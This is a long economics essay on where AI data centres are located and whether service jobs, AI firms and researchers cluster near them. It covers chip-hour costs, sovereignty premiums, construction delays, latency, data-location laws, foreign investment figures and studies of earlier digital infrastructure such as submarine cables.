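Data centres are more like aluminium smelters than like the workshops of Sheffield. Baldwin notes that aluminium production needs so much electricity that it tends to be near hydroelectric dams and other cheap sources of power. Data centres can also benefit from being near each other, because several can share a power plant or a fibre route, but that doesn't give service workers such as accountants a reason to move there.

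A place's output can grow enormously without drawing in many people, as happened long before computers. Marshall observed that England's factories made many times as much in his day as in the mid-nineteenth century, yet manufacturing employed the same percentage of the population in 1901 as in 1851. Better machinery accounted for the rest of the growth. The extra workers went mostly into occupations that machines helped very little, such as teaching, medicine and government service.

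AI developers, the companies that train the models, are close to Marshall's original case. Their researchers are scarce, learn a lot from one another and can change employer without moving house. Baldwin uses Silicon Valley as his example of firms that accept very high land and housing prices for such benefits. But these benefits don't require chips nearby. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and rents chips in Abilene, Texas, about 2,000 kilometres away. Researchers and data centres can therefore cluster in different countries, and a government that attracts an enormous data centre shouldn't expect a research community to grow up around it.

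The most uncertain case is firms that build on AI, such as the company that sells an automated support service to the Sydney bank. They buy compute as an input, so the mechanism that Krugman and Venables describe could in principle draw them toward the countries that host it. This happens only if compute is more expensive or harder to get from a distance. If a firm in Manila can rent the same chips at the same price as a firm in Virginia, it saves nothing by being close to them.

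Even moderately cheaper computing power may not be enough to draw service work to the countries that host it. In an invented example, AI handles nine calls in ten, and for each batch of calls a support firm in Virginia pays $7 in wages, $20 for compute and $10 for everything else, or $37 in total. Its rival in Manila pays a quarter as much in wages but 10% more for compute, so it spends $1.75, $22 and $10, or $33.75 in total. The Manila firm stays cheaper until the Virginia firm's wage bill falls below about $2.70. Wages are then only about a twelfth of the Virginia firm's costs, so hardly any jobs are left to move, though the sales and profits could still go to Virginia.

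Losing access to the best models could hurt a firm more than paying 10% more. If suppliers reserve those models for customers in their own country, or a government restricts access, a firm abroad could lose business however low its wages are. Such restrictions would bring back the trade cost that the internet had removed, giving firms a good reason to locate where the compute is.

Closeness to customers pulls these firms the other way. The Sydney bank's supplier has to understand Australian complaints rules and connect its software to the bank's systems, and may need to send people when something goes wrong. The service is therefore harder to export than the computing it uses. In the two-country model, f is close to 1 for compute and lower for the service. The machines could be almost anywhere while the firm that sells the service stays in Australia.

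The theory gives no reason to expect support workers in Manila to move to where the chips are. Immigration law keeps most of them from moving to Virginia, and the data centre there would have no work for them. Their employers chose Manila for its low wages and large pool of people with the right skills. Baldwin points out that clustering can leave each region with the core of a different industry. The United States could therefore have the chips while the Philippines kept the support staff.

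The Philippine cluster could still shrink, and the forces that built it would then make it shrink further. As AI takes over routine calls, some employers leave or stop hiring. Trained people go into other trades, so the remaining employers find it harder to recruit, and some of them may leave too. Marshall warned that a district with one main industry is liable to extreme depression when demand for its product falls, and that towns with several strong industries cope much better.

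## What decides where AI data centres are built

An economist at the World Bank estimated in July 2026 that Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest country in which to produce AI computing, but it has only 5 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity, a twentieth of what a single large AI site can use. The two-country model of footloose capital predicts that the world's AI chips would be in the cheapest places. In that model, a firm that can export almost for free will move abroad to save a fraction of 1%, and the cost of producing AI computing differs between countries by far more than that.

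Cheap production clearly matters less than the theory suggests. Two models published in 2026 explain this differently. In one, buyers and lenders do not trust the cheapest countries. In the other, how quickly a company can get its chips running matters most.

### The cost of an hour of chip time

An AI data centre earns money by the hour of chip use, so costs are easiest to compare per chip-hour. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $25,000 and lasts four years, and customers use it 70% of the time. Its share of the building, cooling plant and electrical equipment costs another $6,250 and lasts fifteen years. The chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including power for cooling. The owner also pays lenders and shareholders for the use of their money, at a yearly rate called the cost of capital.

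The dollar and kilowatt figures are invented. The chip's lifetime, its rate of use and the 6% cost of capital are assumptions from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The split between the first two sums comes from a Bank of America estimate, cited in the same paper, that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost.

| Cost per hour of use | Capital at 6%, power at 5 cents per kWh | Capital at 6%, power at 10 cents | Capital at 16%, power at 5 cents |
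|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, server and network | $1.18 | $1.18 | $1.46 |
| Building, cooling and electrical plant | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.18 |
| Electricity | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.06 |
| Total | $1.34 | $1.40 | $1.70 |

Doubling the price of electricity adds less than 5% to the total cost. A hot climate matters even less, since needing a third more power would add only 2 cents per hour. Raising the cost of capital by ten percentage points adds 27%.

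Data centres resemble aluminium smelters in how much electricity they use but not in their costs, because AI chips are so expensive that the power to run them is a small part of the total.

### Lokshin's trade model

Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, asks whether developing countries with cheap energy could export computing power. His model follows David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which countries specialise in what they can produce relatively cheaply. He starts with each country's cost of producing a chip-hour, which includes hardware, electricity and buildings. Where a government subsidises electricity, he uses a price that would cover the cost of supply, because otherwise the subsidy alone could make a country look competitive.

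Lokshin then adds the costs of selling to a buyer in another country. Latency works like the transport cost in Krugman's model. It applies to inference but not to training, which can happen anywhere. Buyers also attach a sovereignty premium to computing done in a country they do not trust. The premium differs for each pair of countries, so the same data centre can be acceptable to one buyer and out of the question for another. In simplified form:

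price to the buyer = production cost × latency factor × (1 + sovereignty premium)

Suppose a buyer can get a chip-hour at home for $1.34, while a foreign country can produce it for $1.14, or 15% less. Latency adds nothing to the cost of training, so the foreign offer is cheaper as long as any premium on foreign computing is below about 17%. If latency adds 5% to the cost of inference, the premium must be below about 12%.

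Each country also has a capacity limit, which Lokshin estimates from its electricity use. Without this limit, a small country with very cheap power could supply the whole world in the model, even if its grid could not run one large data centre.

Lokshin sets the model's inputs to match real data for 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a chip-hour and sells at much the same price everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but once he includes the premium, they lose nearly all their potential exports to the rich countries of the OECD.

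Expensive capital makes their position worse. Lokshin estimates that a local operator in a developing country, paying ten percentage points more for capital than a hyperscaler from an OECD country, spends about $0.29 more per chip-hour. That is roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers, which works out at about $0.07. In the example above, the extra $0.29 would more than cancel the foreign producer's $0.20 advantage, even if buyers trusted that producer completely.

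### Which assumptions carry the result

The finding about hardware holds up even if chips last longer, since a life of six years instead of four would lower the hardware share in the invented example only from 88% to 84%. The assumption that hardware costs the same everywhere is weaker, because American export controls keep the best chips out of some countries at any price. Relaxing that assumption would mostly strengthen Lokshin's conclusion, since the countries that buyers distrust often have trouble getting chips.

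The near-disappearance of exports depends much more on the size of the sovereignty premium. When costs differ by at most 20%, a premium of 25% removes every exporter, while a premium of 5% removes few. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) lists the data behind the model, including measures of governance and the rule of law, but nothing on what buyers have paid to avoid a particular country, so the premium has to be inferred from indirect evidence. It may also vary widely by type of work. A bank might refuse to send its customers' records to Central Asia at any price but not care where a computer summarises published court rulings.

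The country rankings are also less certain than the overall pattern. Lokshin compiled electricity prices by hand for about twenty countries, estimated each country's data centre capacity from consultants' figures, and assigned the grid quality scores himself. Because costs are so close together, small errors in these inputs could easily change which country comes first.

The financing gap depends on who owns the data centre as well as where it is. If Microsoft builds in Kenya with its own money, it avoids much of the extra cost that a Kenyan company would face, though investors may still want some compensation for the risk. The siting model by Qu and colleagues, discussed below, uses national capital costs for local firms and a global rate plus a country risk premium for multinationals. Expensive local capital may therefore do more to put data centres in poor countries under foreign ownership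 than to prevent them from being built there.

Another World Bank working paper, *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), supports Lokshin's emphasis on institutions. It applies the theory that countries export whatever makes heavy use of the resources they have in abundance, and concludes that skills, regulation and risk also shape which countries specialise in cloud services. The World Bank's *Data as a Commodity*, however, observes that cloud services are becoming interchangeable and compete increasingly on cost. If buyers came to see chip-hours as interchangeable, even a 12% saving could decide where they buy, and low-cost countries would have a better chance than Lokshin's results suggest.

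### The cost of a year's delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, look at the choice from the point of view of a hyperscaler. They model a 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips in each of ten countries. The model adds up revenue, costs and taxes over twelve years, plus the value of the business at the end, and discounts later sums because money is worth less the longer a company has to wait for it. A site in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion by this measure. Various setbacks would reduce that value as follows:

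| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Operation starts a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers bear 60% | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

Most of the model's cost of delay comes from discounting. If a project worth $10 billion happens a year later and the cost of capital is 6%, its value today falls to $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion. That loss of about $570 million is very close to the model's figure, so the result depends on the project being as profitable as assumed.

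The finding that a year's delay costs more than a doubling of electricity prices is quite sensitive to the assumed revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds when revenue falls, a 12% drop would cut the value by about a fifth, and the two costs would be about equal. They assume that an hour on one of the chips initially sells for $10, slightly below the lowest on-demand price they found, but large customers on long contracts usually pay less than on-demand prices. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out some costs of delay, such as the customers an AI developer may lose while a rival trains a better model.

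The time it takes to get a data centre running varies a lot between countries. The researchers estimate that a large site takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, against 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The US estimate is based on about twenty sites, but some of the others rest on a handful of projects. The figure for sites on the Indian grid relies mainly on two data centres built by one company. The difference between Germany and the United States is probably real, but the Emirates' two-month lead over the United States could easily be an error.

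Most of the delay comes from the electricity grid. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies can build a large data centre in one to two years, whereas new transmission lines take four to eight. New sites in Northern Virginia wait five to seven years for a connection. Some companies avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner, though the power costs more and turbines are scarce. One of the largest turbine manufacturers has sold out through 2028.

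Public projects can be even slower. The first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's site in Abilene in June 2025, and about 100,000 were running by December. That June, the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI data centres, but a year later nobody had started construction.

In the model, the Emirates come first and the United States second, about 3.5% behind. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Differences this small cannot alone explain why the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute. The Gulf countries may also lack the electricity to overtake it, since together they generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States.

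The two models conflict less than they seem to, because each leaves out factors that the other includes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give every country the same 6% cost of capital and the same revenue, so distrust and expensive finance cannot affect their ranking. Lokshin lists no data on construction times. The Carnegie model suits a rich company choosing among countries where it is already willing to build, and Lokshin's helps explain why there are few such countries. Kyrgyzstan, for example, would gain little from issuing permits faster if few foreign customers wanted to use its data centres.

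Qu and colleagues model what would happen if companies put new data centres where power was available and sent the work there over fibre-optic cables, instead of waiting for local grids to expand. The model covers 149 countries and more than 240,000 transmission lines, and excludes regions where investors would face a high risk of not recovering their money. The best locations in the model are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. This strategy could bring more than 95% of delayed capacity into operation in 2030.

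They also find that construction would cost 44–47% less. This is consistent with Lokshin's narrow spread because their construction costs cover land, buildings, cooling and power equipment but not chips. If those items are a fifth of the capital cost, the saving is about 9% of the total. The plan also assumes that customers and governments would allow the work to move, since the model has no constraint for data laws or distrust.

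### How far away the chips can be

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between places 10,000 km apart takes about 100 milliseconds over a straight cable. Real routes are slower because cables do not run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* gives a round trip of 344 milliseconds between its regions in southern Brazil and Southeast Asia. If the two regions are about 16,000 km apart, a round trip over a straight cable would take about 160 milliseconds.

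A language model takes much longer than that to write an answer. The DeepSeek model described in *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* produces about 78 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A 200-word reply is about 270 tokens and takes about 3.5 seconds, so an extra 0.1 seconds makes it 3% slower. Small models are faster, but the three quickest in the *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report* still needed 1.9 to 2.7 seconds to finish a reply. A customer asking the Sydney bank a question would hardly notice whether the answer came from Sydney or Virginia.

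The delay can add up when a task needs many round trips. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, calculate total delay as the time to reach the service, plus the network delay multiplied by the number of exchanges, plus waiting and computing time. If the bank's records are in Sydney and a model in Virginia checks them ten times while handling a complaint, with each round trip taking 0.2 seconds, distance adds 2 seconds. The supplier can avoid most of this delay by copying the necessary records to the model in a single transfer, if the law and the bank allow it.

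Luo and Yang simulated how a company might divide inference among ten locations when it weighs electricity prices, carbon emissions, delay and the cost of moving data:

| Type of work | Delay it tolerates | Share sent to places chosen for their energy |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat and assistants | 0.1–0.3 seconds | almost none |
| Ordinary questions and answers | 0.5–1.5 seconds | 13% |
| Background tasks that an AI agent carries out | 5–60 seconds | 69% |
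| Batches of documents | minutes to hours | 79% |

These shares depend on tolerances that Luo and Yang assumed rather than measured. A limit of 0.3 seconds for live chat seems too strict when models take seconds to finish a reply, so the simulation probably keeps too much text-based work close to users. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think latency is not a significant factor in most current uses of AI, but expect it to matter more for live translation, self-driving cars and industrial robots. Latency also matters for phone calls, because callers notice a pause before every answer, but the chips don't have to be in the caller's own city.

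Sending work far away also saves little. In Luo and Yang's simulation, a company saves about 10% of its electricity bill by moving work between regions. If electricity is about 5% of the cost of a chip-hour, as in the first example above, that is about 0.5% of the total cost. A company is more likely to send work abroad because chips are available there than because power is cheap.

Latency alone would therefore favour a few regional data centres over a single one for the world or one in every country. Microsoft measured 91 milliseconds of latency between its Southeast Asian region and eastern Australia, which is fast enough for most of the bank's work and probably for the Manila contractor too.

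### Laws on where data must stay

A lower price can make up for latency, but not for breaking data-location laws. Luo and Yang's model excludes any location where a task would be illegal, however cheap that location is. The simulation does not apply this rule, so it overstates how mobile real work is.

Some governments require companies to keep certain data in the country, often personal, financial or government records. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that such laws will force AI providers to run some work locally, as the laws did with earlier cloud services. The effect should be stronger on inference, which handles customers' data every day, than on training. Other laws can push training to other countries, such as copyright rules that limit the use of text and images.

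A large country has the most to gain from such a law. India or Brazil has enough customers to fill a data centre, so a provider will probably build one to keep their business. In a small country, a provider might withdraw because the market doesn't justify the cost, or charge more. Writing about Central Asia, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that overly restrictive regulation can slow the growth of a market that already has little power and few connections. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan together had just over 4,700 server racks in 2025. Even at a generous 10 kilowatts per rack, the total is 47 MW, less than half the capacity of the site in the Carnegie model.

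An Australian law of this kind would determine where the Sydney bank's chips are but not who owns them, so the bank's American supplier could comply by renting chips in Sydney from an American hyperscaler. The Manila contractor might lose more, because a strictly worded law could also stop its staff from opening the bank's records.

### Where the investment goes

Economists at the World Bank Group have compiled the best recent figures on cross-border investment. Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, report that companies announced over $320 billion of foreign investment in data centres in 2025, nearly a quarter of all foreign direct investment. They also give totals by region from 2016 to September 2025:

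| Destination | Announced by foreign investors | Of which from North American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | $336 billion | $199 billion |
| East Asia and Pacific | $244 billion | $133 billion |
| North America | $98 billion | $20 billion |
| Latin America and Caribbean | $49 billion | $35 billion |
| Africa | $33 billion | $13 billion |
| Middle East | $29 billion | $20 billion |
| Emerging Europe | $10 billion | $6 billion |

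North America's total is low because the figures leave out what American firms spend at home. Western Europe comes first despite expensive power and, in Germany and Britain, long waits for grid connections. Neither model predicts its lead from costs or speed. Rich customers who want their data nearby are a more likely reason.

Among developing countries, Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most data centre investment. Lokshin places all three in the middle of his cost ranking, which fits his argument that cheap production is not enough to attract it. India fits the Carnegie model badly because building there is slow. One company opened a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Microsoft nevertheless announced $17.5 billion of data centre investment in India in December 2025. The model assumes the same revenue everywhere, so it leaves out the appeal of India's large market.

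Malaysia is a better example of the value of speed. Aykut and colleagues say it has an office that simplifies permits for digital investors. It is also next to Singapore, a major business centre with little land.

China offers a rough test of the sovereignty premium, because buyers choosing between its provinces have no foreign government to distrust. Energy-intensive computing there has moved from the east to western provinces where power is cheaper. But the government encouraged this shift and directed much of it, so it is weaker evidence than a free choice by companies would be.

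Armenia fits Lokshin's model less well. A $4 billion project is installing 50,000 AI chips there, although the country has no large home market. Kazakhstan is also developing computing capacity for neighbouring markets, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan AI Infrastructure* (2026). Regional sales fit the model better, because neighbours may attach a smaller premium than buyers in Europe or the United States.

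Announcements are an uncertain guide to what companies will build. Aykut and colleagues report that Chinese firms announced $41 billion of projects in Brazil in 2025, but their regional figures show only $6 billion going from all of East Asia to Latin America by that September. Either Chinese firms announced nearly all of the $41 billion in the last three months of the year, or the two counts include different things. In either case, a few announcements can nearly double a region's total.

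The Gulf looks less important in these foreign investment figures than in the news because local investors pay for much of the construction there. Emirati firms announced $75 billion of data centres abroad, more than twice what the whole Middle East received from foreign investors.

Building in the region has also become riskier. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs by 10% and added a moderate insurance premium, a site in the Emirates would be worth 1.7% less than one in the United States. With a year's delay, a 20% rise in building costs and double the premium, the gap would grow to 7.8%, and the Emirates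 would fall from first place to sixth.

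## Whether work followed earlier digital infrastructure

Most AI data centres are too new to show whether service work will follow them. Economists have had longer to study earlier digital infrastructure, such as business internet connections, cheap computers, submarine cables and ordinary cloud data centres. Most of their studies measure what happened in places that gained better access to computing, wherever the machines were. They are therefore a better guide to the prospects of a contractor in Manila that rents distant chips than to those of a Texas town that hosts them.

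### The internet boom in rich American counties

Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, studied US counties between 1995 and 2000, when businesses were rapidly adopting the internet. They compared each county's wage growth with local firms' investment in advanced internet technology, meaning uses beyond email and web browsing. Firms all over the country used the internet, but this investment was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6% of counties. Those counties already had large populations, high incomes, educated workers and many firms that relied on information technology. In the other 94%, the two seemed unrelated.

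CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012) describes a sample of nearly 87,000 businesses with more than 100 employees each. Over the five years, wages rose by 28% in the 163 counties that benefited and by 20% elsewhere. The internet did not necessarily cause the whole gap, because the late 1990s were a boom for technology companies, and rich counties full of such companies might have pulled ahead anyway.

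The result still suggests that infrastructure alone does not spread prosperity. Similar technology was on sale in nearly every county, but wages rose with it only where firms already had the staff and customers to use it well.

### Cheap computers and large cities

*Urban-Biased Growth* (Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh, 2020) covers a longer period, from 1980 to 2015. It ranks the 722 commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) of the continental United States by population density. In 1980, the average worker in the densest group, New York and Chicago, earned 32% more than the average worker in the sparsest. By 2015, the gap was 71%.

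Nearly all of the widening came from business services, a broad category that includes technology, finance and professional firms. The gap there grew from 40% to 117%, while it hardly changed in the rest of the economy. Workplaces with more than 100 employees accounted for over two-thirds of the change within business services. The trend included workers without a college degree, so it was not simply a rise in graduates' pay.

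Eckert and his co-authors attribute this to the falling price of IT. Computers became cheaper everywhere, but large firms gained the most because they spend more on IT per worker than small ones do. Many of the large business-services firms were in dense cities, and as their profits rose they bid up local wages. To test the explanation, the economists built a model of the US economy in which only the price of IT changed from its 1980 level. In a revised version, Eckert and colleagues (2025) find that cheaper IT alone accounts for about 75% of the increase in the link between wages and density. The figure depends heavily on the assumption that larger firms use more IT per worker. When the researchers removed that assumption in an earlier version, cheaper IT had almost no effect on where wages grew.

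If AI works the same way, most of the gains will go to the places with its heaviest users. New York would benefit more than Abilene, even though the chips are in Abilene. But the computers of 1980 to 2015 seem to have made office workers in big cities more valuable to their employers. AI may replace some of those workers instead, and the same cities could then lose the most.

Both American studies also compare places within one country, where workers can move to a booming city. Between countries, a similar pattern would probably show up more in wages and profits than in the number of jobs.

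### Submarine cables and jobs in Africa

Ten high-speed submarine cables reached Africa between 2009 and 2012. According to the American Economic Association, the continent's international internet capacity rose about twenty-fold from 2009 to 2014. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, used the cables as a natural experiment, because countries were connected at different times and engineering delays made the exact year partly a matter of chance. Within each country, internet speeds should have risen most near the national fibre network.

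Hjort and Poulsen therefore used surveys from 12 countries to compare people living within about 560 metres of a fibre line with people up to about 11 kilometres away, before and after each country's cable arrived. The chance of having a job rose near the lines by 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the survey, and the gains were mainly in skilled occupations. They found little sign that the new jobs had come at the expense of other places.

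These results have not held up well. Roodman (2024), in a comment with the same title, rebuilt much of the data and argues that the 560-metre limit has no clear technical basis. Most Africans get broadband by mobile phone, and in 2012 the continent had 51 million wireless subscriptions and 2 million wired ones. In one of the surveys, the places Hjort and Poulsen had classed as connected were less likely to have 3G mobile coverage than those they had classed as unconnected.

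Roodman corrected the locations of some survey sites and then drew the zones more widely, so that they matched actual broadband coverage better. The average effect across the three surveys fell sharply:

| Version | Rise in the chance of having a job | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 3.6 points | 1.2 |
| Corrected data and locations | 2.6 points | 0.7 |
| Wider zones that fit broadband coverage better | 0.4 to 0.5 points | 0.7 |

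With a standard error of 0.7, the last row is consistent with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about two. That rules out the large original effect but not a modest one. A call centre needs a fast, steady connection more than its workers need mobile coverage, so if the benefits came mainly from wired offices near the fibre lines, wider zones would also understate the gains in service exports.

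The evidence on exporting is weaker still. Hjort and Poulsen reported that more firms opened near the cables and that exports grew. Roodman found that one source for these results, the World Bank's company surveys, contributed useful information only from Nigeria. Those surveys record only which state a Nigerian firm is in, which gives almost no information about its distance from a cable.

In this experiment, Africa gained better access to computers that were mostly elsewhere. So even if the original result were right, it would show jobs growing where people use distant computers, and the reanalysis makes it doubtful that employment grew much.

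### Cables and service exports

Country-level studies measure exports more directly. El-Sahli (2020), in *Submarine cables, the internet backbone and the trade in services*, compared the number of cables reaching each of 143 coastal countries, 113 of them developing, with its trade in eleven kinds of services from 1995 to 2012. More cables went with more trade in some sectors. Developing countries gained in more sectors than rich ones and lost in none. Across the whole sample, exports of communication services fell, perhaps because email and video calls replaced services that people used to buy.

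Countries that already export many services have more reason to lay cables, so a simple comparison could mistake a result of trade for its cause. To address this, El-Sahli uses instruments, which are factors that affect the number of cables but should not affect service trade in any other way. One is a country's sea distance from the world's large trading nations, since longer cables cost more. This choice is reasonable but imperfect, because remote countries may sell fewer services for other reasons, such as awkward time zones or fewer personal contacts. El-Sahli controls for remoteness, but it is hard to separate from sea distance.

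More recent estimates are larger. *Mobile Internet Growth and Services Trade* (Haimiti, Hauk and Jakaria, 2025) uses data on more than 100 countries from 2004 to 2019 and finds that when the share of people online rises by 10% in an exporting country, its services exports rise by about 6.8%. Imports rise by a similar amount when more people are online in the importing country. The effects are strongest in telecommunications, computing and finance.

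At that rate, doubling the number of users would raise a country's services exports by about 60%. In an earlier study that Haimiti and colleagues review, Choi (2010) estimated the increase at only 2–4%. Differences in method and period could explain part of the gap, but the larger estimate probably also includes the effects of other changes that came with internet use, such as better schools and rising incomes.

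*Digital connectivity and firm participation in foreign markets* (2025) covers trade between 48 countries from 1997 to 2014. When a cable directly linked two countries, the number of firms exporting from one to the other tended to rise in rich countries and fall in developing ones, most of all in the poorest. The two-country model of footloose capital would predict this, because its smaller market can lose firms when the connection improves. But the finding is only an association, and it concerns the number of exporters, so a country could lose many small exporters and still sell more abroad if the remaining ones grew.

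The mix of a developing country's exports may matter as much as their volume. *Digital Connectedness and Exports Upgrading* finds that cable links to major markets led to more complex exports in 60 developing countries between 1995 and 2017, though the effect varied by region.

Cables also make the internet cheaper. Across 150 countries over 12 years, Cariolle, Houngbonon and colleagues estimate that doubling cable capacity cut prices by 30–50%. Lower prices help the Manila contractor reach its Australian clients and the chips in Virginia, but they also help any foreign AI company that wants to sell to those clients.

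The country studies moderately support the view that digital connections raise service exports from developing countries, but they offer no support for the view that a country must host the computers. India and the Philippines became large exporters of services by connecting to foreign customers, without needing a large share of the world's data centres.

### Where the ordinary cloud has its buildings

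Most data centres were built for storage, websites and business software rather than AI, so they give earlier evidence of where computing and service exports go together. Papadakis and Savona (2024), in *The Uneven Geography of Digital Infrastructure*, counted data centres and cloud facilities in 134 countries. One in three was in the United States, and almost half were in the United States, Germany and Britain, which are also among the top exporters of digital services.

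The order of countries changes when data centres are counted per person. The United States has 7 per million people, Britain 5 and Germany 4. The highest figures belong to small places, many of them financial centres and tax havens, including Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Luxembourg and Singapore. This is partly because small populations raise the rate. A territory of 70,000 people with a single data centre would have 14 per million, twice the American rate. Finance is the largest part of digital exports from these small places, whereas business services and computing lead worldwide.

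Large exporters of services clearly tend to have many data centres, but there are several possible reasons. Data centres may help local firms to export, firms that export a lot may need more data centres, or a large, rich economy may have plenty of both. In the financial centres, low taxes and strict privacy laws could attract banks, company records and the servers that store them, without any of these attracting the others. Papadakis and Savona leave the question open because their source, a live commercial directory, does not list opening dates. With those dates, researchers could check whether exports grew faster after data centres opened.

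The directory doesn't record size either, so a room of servers in Luxembourg counts the same as a campus in Virginia. This helps explain why the United States has a third of the facilities but 72% of the AI compute. The figures are therefore a poor guide to where AI work is done, but they show that countries that succeed at very different kinds of services often host many data centres.

### Jobs in and around a data centre

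A data centre could still attract service work indirectly if it employed many skilled people or drew other firms to the area. The first is unlikely. Papadakis and Savona cite a set of large American projects that received at least $811 million in tax relief and created 837 permanent jobs, or nearly $1 million per job. They took the figures from newspaper reports and call the exercise casual, but data centres would still be small employers after any plausible correction.

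Alabama offers tax relief to data centres that invest at least $400 million and create at least 20 jobs. At the invented chip prices in the earlier chip-hour example, a 100 MW site would cost about $2.6 billion, and the same ratio of jobs to investment would require about 130 permanent jobs, or roughly 1.3 per megawatt. That is a legal minimum, so real sites may employ several times as many people, though still fewer than a large call centre.

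Aykut and colleagues report that large projects often employ thousands of workers at the peak of construction, and that few of these jobs last into operation. A region can keep its construction workers employed for years, but only if new projects keep starting.

Northern Virginia has had data centre growth for longer than almost anywhere else, and its clearest gain is tax revenue. Loudoun County expected nearly $900 million from data centres in the 2025 fiscal year. This money pays for schools and roads, and data centres add little demand for either because they employ few people. The drawbacks include noise, environmental damage and possibly higher land prices. The county is also near Washington, where software firms sell to the federal government, so a cluster of technology companies there is weak evidence that data centres attract them.

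Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is a newer case. Companies promise far more jobs from Malaysian projects than from the American ones. Google says its $2 billion investment will support about 26,500 jobs by 2030, and Amazon expects its $6.2 billion investment to support about 3,500 jobs a year. By Alabama's ratio, $2 billion would require 100 permanent jobs, so Google's figure must consist almost entirely of other jobs, such as those in construction, at suppliers and at firms that use its cloud. The jobs at cloud customers could be real, but many of those firms could have used a Google data centre in Singapore instead, so their jobs do not depend on the building in Malaysia.

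Companies can also put servers in Johor and keep their offices, managers and clients nearby in Singapore. Malaysia then gets the construction work, some tax and a heavier load on its power grid, while much of the service income may stay in Singapore.

Aykut and colleagues expect data centres to attract software development, cybersecurity and AI research, but they do not measure how often this has happened. They cite estimates that AI and cloud computing add 3–4% to GDP in Singapore, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and less than 1% in Vietnam and Indonesia, although Indonesia has been one of Asia's leading builders of data centres. The estimates count spending as well as its wider effects, so they partly reflect how much richer economies spend. They are still consistent with the American studies, in which the users of computing gained more than its hosts.

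### Where AI companies and specialists gather

AI companies are much more concentrated in a few countries than AI users are. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* lists the 17 leading publicly traded AI companies at the end of 2025. Eleven were American, two were Chinese, and the others were in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Many of the best-known private developers are also American, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or Chinese, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

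Firms that build applications on AI models seem to be more spread out than firms that build the models. The World Bank reports that from 2020 to 2024, major American AI companies took part in about 70% of business deals involving AI models but only 33% of those involving applications. This fits the economics, since training a leading model takes a lot of money and rare skills, whereas a developer in São Paulo or Kigali can build an application on a model that somebody else has paid for. The price of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later, so an application company has little reason to be near the chips.

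For the most accomplished researchers, the Bank uses a commercial database of 658,000 people with a record of AI publications, inventions or models. In 2025, about 220,500 of them worked in the United States, followed by 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. The US share, about a third, is much smaller than its share of the compute.

Migration is more uneven than the totals. From the end of 2011 to the end of 2024, the United States had an average net gain of 197 of these people a month, followed by Britain with 20, Germany with 17 and Canada with 13. India had a net loss of about 200 a month. If those averages are right, India lost about 31,000 people over the 13 years, more than half the number still working there. The data exclude China, where many AI researchers train and a growing number may stay, so they cannot show how far the American lead extends.

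The figures for ordinary AI workers are different. In 2025, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland had the largest net inflows of these workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members. Like data centres per head, this measure favours small countries, and it counts people who may only have added AI skills to their profiles before changing jobs. Still, it suggests that a country can attract people who apply AI even if companies don't train the leading models there.

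### Chips, talent or capital

Specialists could be gathering in the United States because it has the chips, because other specialists are there, or because investors are. The World Bank favours an explanation in which skilled people attract companies and venture capital, which pay for more research and new firms, which attract more skilled people. The Bank uses this cycle, which resembles Marshall's account of the cutlery trade, to explain the San Francisco Bay Area's lasting lead. The migration figures fit the cycle, but they would look much the same if everyone were simply following high salaries.

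The claim that specialists move to where the chips are has the weakest support. OpenAI was a leading developer in San Francisco for years before its chips began arriving in Abilene, so the company came first and its spending then determined where the machines went. The Bay Area remains the main centre of research despite the huge data centres in Texas. Britain is slow to build data centres, yet it attracted more top researchers than any other country except the United States.

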